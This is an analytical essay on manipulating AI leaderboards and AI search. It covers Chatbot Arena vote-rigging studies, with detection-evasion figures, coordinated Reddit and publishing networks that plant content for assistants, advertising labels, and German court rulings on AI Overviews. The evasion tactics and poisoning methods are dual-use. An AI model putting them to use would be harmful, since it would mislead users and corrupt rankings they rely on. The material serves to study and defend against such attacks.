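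In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes. Rigging votes only when the attackers' own model appears is inefficient, because any one model takes part in about 1% of contests. With 20,000 new votes, this approach raised a model by about four places on average, while rigging every vote raised it by about ten. In the abstract, they claim gains from "hundreds" of votes, but their main tests used 20,000, so hundreds are presumably enough only for a small rise among closely matched models.

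A second team's estimates look lower because they count only votes in contests that include the target model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that moving a model up or down one place takes fewer than 1,000 such votes. Moving up four places took 381 votes for the lowest-ranked model considered and 3,127 for the model in fifth place. If a model appears in 1% of contests, someone has to go through about 38,000 contests to cast 381 votes in those that include it. That is much easier to notice than 381 votes, so Huang and colleagues suggest tracking all of a user's interactions.

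Attackers also have to work out which model wrote each answer. Min and colleagues trained a small program on 4,000 answers from each of 25 models, and it identified which model had written a new answer 79% of the time. It did about as well or better on answers from the real site, though they tried only three models there. When the attackers could not identify the models in half the contests, their better method still gained six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other people reduced their gain by only about one place.

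The team then tried three defences. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a fourth defence, against companies that enter extra models to raise their own models' rankings.

| Defence | Result in simulation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Removed about 80% of the gain from abstaining whenever the favoured model is absent | Attackers can vote at random instead |
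| Flag users whose votes differ from normal patterns | Caught random voting and one of the two methods that rig every vote | When that method cast about 20% of its votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attackers kept most of their gain |
| Discard votes for a model that was expected to lose | Cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting | Also discards honest votes |
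| Give less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Cut the largest gain from entering extra models from 15 places to 8 | The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81 |

Discarding unexpected votes also does harm that the table understates. If one model should beat another 70% of the time, honest voters will still prefer the weaker one 30% of the time. Removing those votes makes the favourite appear to win every time, and makes it harder for a model that has improved to rise in the rankings. A similar defence applied to ratings of an assistant's answers would favour the answers it already gives.

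The fourth defence has a precedent in elections. Under the Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below them. Candidates can gain by getting friends to stand, since the friends push rivals down the lists. Nauru uses a variant that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, which makes low places nearly worthless. Fleisig and colleagues cite research suggesting that such tactics are much less effective in Nauru than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The scoring method for chatbot rankings amounts to a Borda count, as in Kiribati.

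More votes make a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to their number. In a set of about 100,000 votes, Fleisig and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 dishonest ones to move many models two or three places, and the number needed grew roughly in line with the total. On LMArena's main list, which has more than five million votes, moving a model that far might take up to 100,000 dishonest votes. The coordinated group's share of the votes matters here, unlike in the experiments with trigger strings in training text, because every honest vote affects the same ranking. The same is probably true of ratings of an assistant's answers to one popular question, but on an obscure subject there would be almost no honest ratings to offset the dishonest ones.

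All three teams ran their simulations on past votes rather than on the live ranking. The simulations only partly reproduce the site's existing defences, which include daily vote limits, bot detection and a rule that cancels a vote if an answer reveals the model's name. The results therefore show that the scoring method is weak, but the number of votes a real attack would need remains uncertain. Fleisig and colleagues propose requiring voters to log in and verify themselves, so that rigging the ranking would take many people. They concede that a group would still be difficult to detect if it spread the work or manipulated only some of its votes.

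### What the platforms remove

Defending against coordinated accounts is hardest for Reddit, since assistants rely so heavily on its comments. A spokesperson told AdNews that the company uses language models to find "subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior". Recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Reddit also reports catching 25,000 fake posts and comments, but the article doesn't give the period for that figure or the number that targeted AI systems. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from it either, because the number of fakes Reddit missed is unknown.

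Reddit also plans to make suspicious automated accounts prove that a human runs them, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. This would make each bot harder to run, but it would not stop a marketing employee with a few accounts or the volunteers behind the rabies joke on r/poisonai.

Reddit's decision to leave r/poisonai alone as satire fits its policy. Reddit's spokesperson said the policy prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events or passes itself off as human. A joke written by a person might not break that rule, even if someone believed it. The decision makes sense for a forum whose readers can see the joke, but it leaves search companies to deal with the problem.

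Moderators also struggle to tell advertising from ordinary posts. The moderators of r/biohackers told 404 Media about a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice on cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After the thread had attracted comments, the user added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking for it. The moderators believe that the app's makers wrote the thread and used bots for some of the comments. A check when the thread was posted would have found a harmless question, so platforms need to check posts again after users edit them. Tingwei Zhang, who led the experiments on planted Reddit comments, pointed out that moderators can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant just because an AI might read the recommendation.

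Zhang's co-author Hal Triedman mentioned biometric checks before posting as a technical possibility, but did not advocate them. Such checks would make a Sybil attack harder, but they would also end anonymous discussion of drugs, illness or politics, which is much of what makes Reddit useful to readers and to assistants.

AI companies have mostly announced measures against bad pages or bad model behaviour. DeepSeek has promised a search service that filters out GEO manipulation, and OpenAI now tests for flattery before it releases a model. Neither measure addresses a group of real users who upvote the same claim. OpenAI also bans accounts it links to covert campaigns, but banning the Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute could not take down the institute's website.

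### When the group is sincere

In one attack that Fleisig and colleagues simulated, the group voted honestly but chose questions that suited the model it favoured. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added contests in Hungarian, a language in which it did well, and some models changed rank with as few as 500 extra contests. A company could hire people to do this, but Hungarian speakers who want better AI in their own language might do the same, and their votes would contain true information about which model serves them best.

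Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the questions and giving each group equal weight. This would stop a flood of Hungarian questions from dominating the ranking. But it would also give each Hungarian voter far more influence than each English one, and a small number of accounts could control the results for a language with few voters. No way of counting is neutral between Hungarian and English voters, so somebody has to decide whose preferences the ranking should represent.

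Defenders of collective action can point out that users supply the data these systems learn from, while companies alone decide how to use it. One person's rating or playlist has almost no effect, so acting together is one of the few ways users can influence a system. Nearly a third of the platform users Fedorova and colleagues surveyed had already tried to influence what others saw. Boycotts and petitions also rely on coordination, and few people consider them fraudulent.

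The opposing argument is that these campaigns affect people who never agreed to take part. People who sign a petition address the public openly, and readers can see how many signed and what they want. Someone who asks an assistant for a good accounting program gets a single answer and doesn't know that a campaign influenced it. The technique is also equally available to fans of an unknown singer and to a record company with money to hire such fans. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

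Deception, disclosure and falsehood are the obvious criteria for distinguishing between campaigns that try to influence a language model, but they give different results.

| Campaign | Who appears to be speaking | Sponsor | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans who add a song to their playlists | The fans themselves | None | No factual claim |
| r/poisonai | Members of a forum that states its purpose | None known | False, as jokes |
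| The Chinese publishing network | Accounts that resemble news outlets or experts | Paying clients, without an advertising label | Some invented rankings and some probably accurate descriptions |
| The Hanover Institute | An apparently independent think tank | An Israeli government agency, named in a small notice | Mostly a selective choice of evidence |

Falsehood is a poor test of manipulation on its own. Under that test, r/poisonai would count as manipulation, but the Hanover Institute largely would not. Platforms would also have to judge the truth of every disputed claim, including sincere mistakes by real movements. Disclosure is also a poor test. The Hanover Institute named its sponsor on its website, but that does little for someone who reads only the assistant's summary, and volunteers have no sponsor to disclose.

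The most practical ground for removing accounts is deception about who is speaking or how many people are. A platform can often establish that one agency runs fifty "experts" without deciding which bicycle is best. Under this test, a platform would remove the Chinese network's accounts but not those of the fans or r/poisonai. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmless from malicious GEO mainly by truthfulness and verifiability, and counts fake endorsements among the malicious methods. That distinction suits a company improving its own website, where the speaker is known.

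An assistant doesn't have to accept something as evidence just because a platform leaves it online. Coordination reduces the value of testimony about facts much more than the value of a count of preferences. When someone asks whether the president is dead, a thousand posts from one forum are worth no more than one, even if the posters are sincere. But a thousand real fans are a thousand pieces of evidence about which song people in Budapest like, even if a fan club told them to speak up. Many shopping questions mix facts and preferences, since "best" can mean either most reliable or most popular, and for these it will remain difficult to tell a fan club from a paid network.

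### Advertising labels

Advertising law already covers part of this problem. In the United States, consumer-protection rules require companies to label paid advertisements clearly, and Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable. Tang and colleagues point out that under the Chinese standard, an unlabelled article that promotes a client is covert advertising even if every word is accurate. This avoids disputes about truth, but the standard applies to the article, and the label can be lost when an assistant turns the article into a recommendation.

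Wen and colleagues propose that assistants mark an answer when its sources have a commercial connection. To avoid accusing honest writers, assistants would add the mark only when they find clear signs such as affiliate links, sponsorship tags in a page's code or structured funding information. Wen and colleagues also want experiments on how users understand the marks, since a mark might make people distrust accurate information.

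Covert advertisers leave these signs out, so the scheme would miss a network that declares nothing while marking an honest blogger who declares an affiliate link. Users might then take an unmarked answer as neutral. Wen and colleagues recognise that firms hiding their motives can already outperform those that advertise openly, and they want search companies to demote sources involved in undisclosed promotion. The companies would first have to find those sources, so the label depends on the same detection of coordinated accounts as the other defences.

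### Who answers for a false answer

A German court has begun to settle when a search company is responsible for what its AI writes. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publishing house and the word for "scam", which Google's search suggestions offered. The AI Overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed its supposed tricks and advised people not to pay unjustified demands. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February, but a similar text was still appearing on 10 February.

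On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the protection that search engines have for other people's content. The overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Above all, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The page it cited first did not mention the publisher.

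Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that an overview nobody could rely on would be of little use. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reported that Google would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final.

Nothing in the case suggests that anyone had planted the false claims, so the ruling may help less against a campaign than it first appears to. LG München I reasoned that Google could check an overview against the pages behind it. That check would have exposed the mix-up, but it would not catch a planted lie, because the cited page contains the lie. The court's remarks about wording and structure could still make Google responsible for repeating such a lie, although the court's most important reason would not apply.

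The court was also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had made the false statements. When content has been planted, a victim can in principle sue whoever published it, but the publisher may be a small account under a false name. This is a good argument for holding the search company responsible as well.

Four days later a Berlin court ruled differently on a perfume maker's complaint that AI Overviews named its brands while pointing shoppers to cheaper "scent twins". According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that the text largely stayed within the search results, linked each statement to a result and did not amount to Google using the trademarks for its own advertising. The law firm considers the two rulings compatible because both depend on whether users would see the text as a summary of sources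 or a statement by Google. The courts also applied different areas of law, so the Berlin decision does not establish that Google may repeat a damaging falsehood if it adds a link.

For victims of a campaign, the response to a complaint may matter more. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that the Munich court expected Google to check a challenged answer against its sources, even if the error was not obvious, but did not impose a general duty to monitor answers. A company smeared by a campaign could use such a procedure, but a misled shopper probably could not. When an assistant recommends a wristband that does not exist, it defames nobody, and the shopper who loses money may never learn why the assistant recommended it.

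Proposals for governing GEO are meant to cover those cases. Wen and colleagues want assistants to briefly explain why they gave an answer and to include a button that shows alternative evidence. They argue that citations are not enough because users never see the sources that the system left out. The button would help only if the alternatives were independent. If one network has flooded a subject, the alternatives could easily come from that network too, so the feature would need to merge near-copies first.

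They also want regulators to make companies describe in general terms how sources become eligible for use in an answer, and they want outside auditors to repeatedly ask assistants the same questions. They estimate that one audit would cost $50 to $300, which a consumer organisation could afford. Auditors would have to vary the wording, though, because in a small test with 30 questions, rephrasing a question always changed which websites Gemini models cited.

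Tang and colleagues propose aiming enforcement at the agencies and their pools of accounts. Removing articles one by one is slow because one client's articles can come from nearly 200 accounts. An agency, however, has customers, prices and a bank account that an investigator can trace. This approach would work best against paid campaigns within one country. It would do little against a foreign government and nothing against volunteers who have broken no advertising law.
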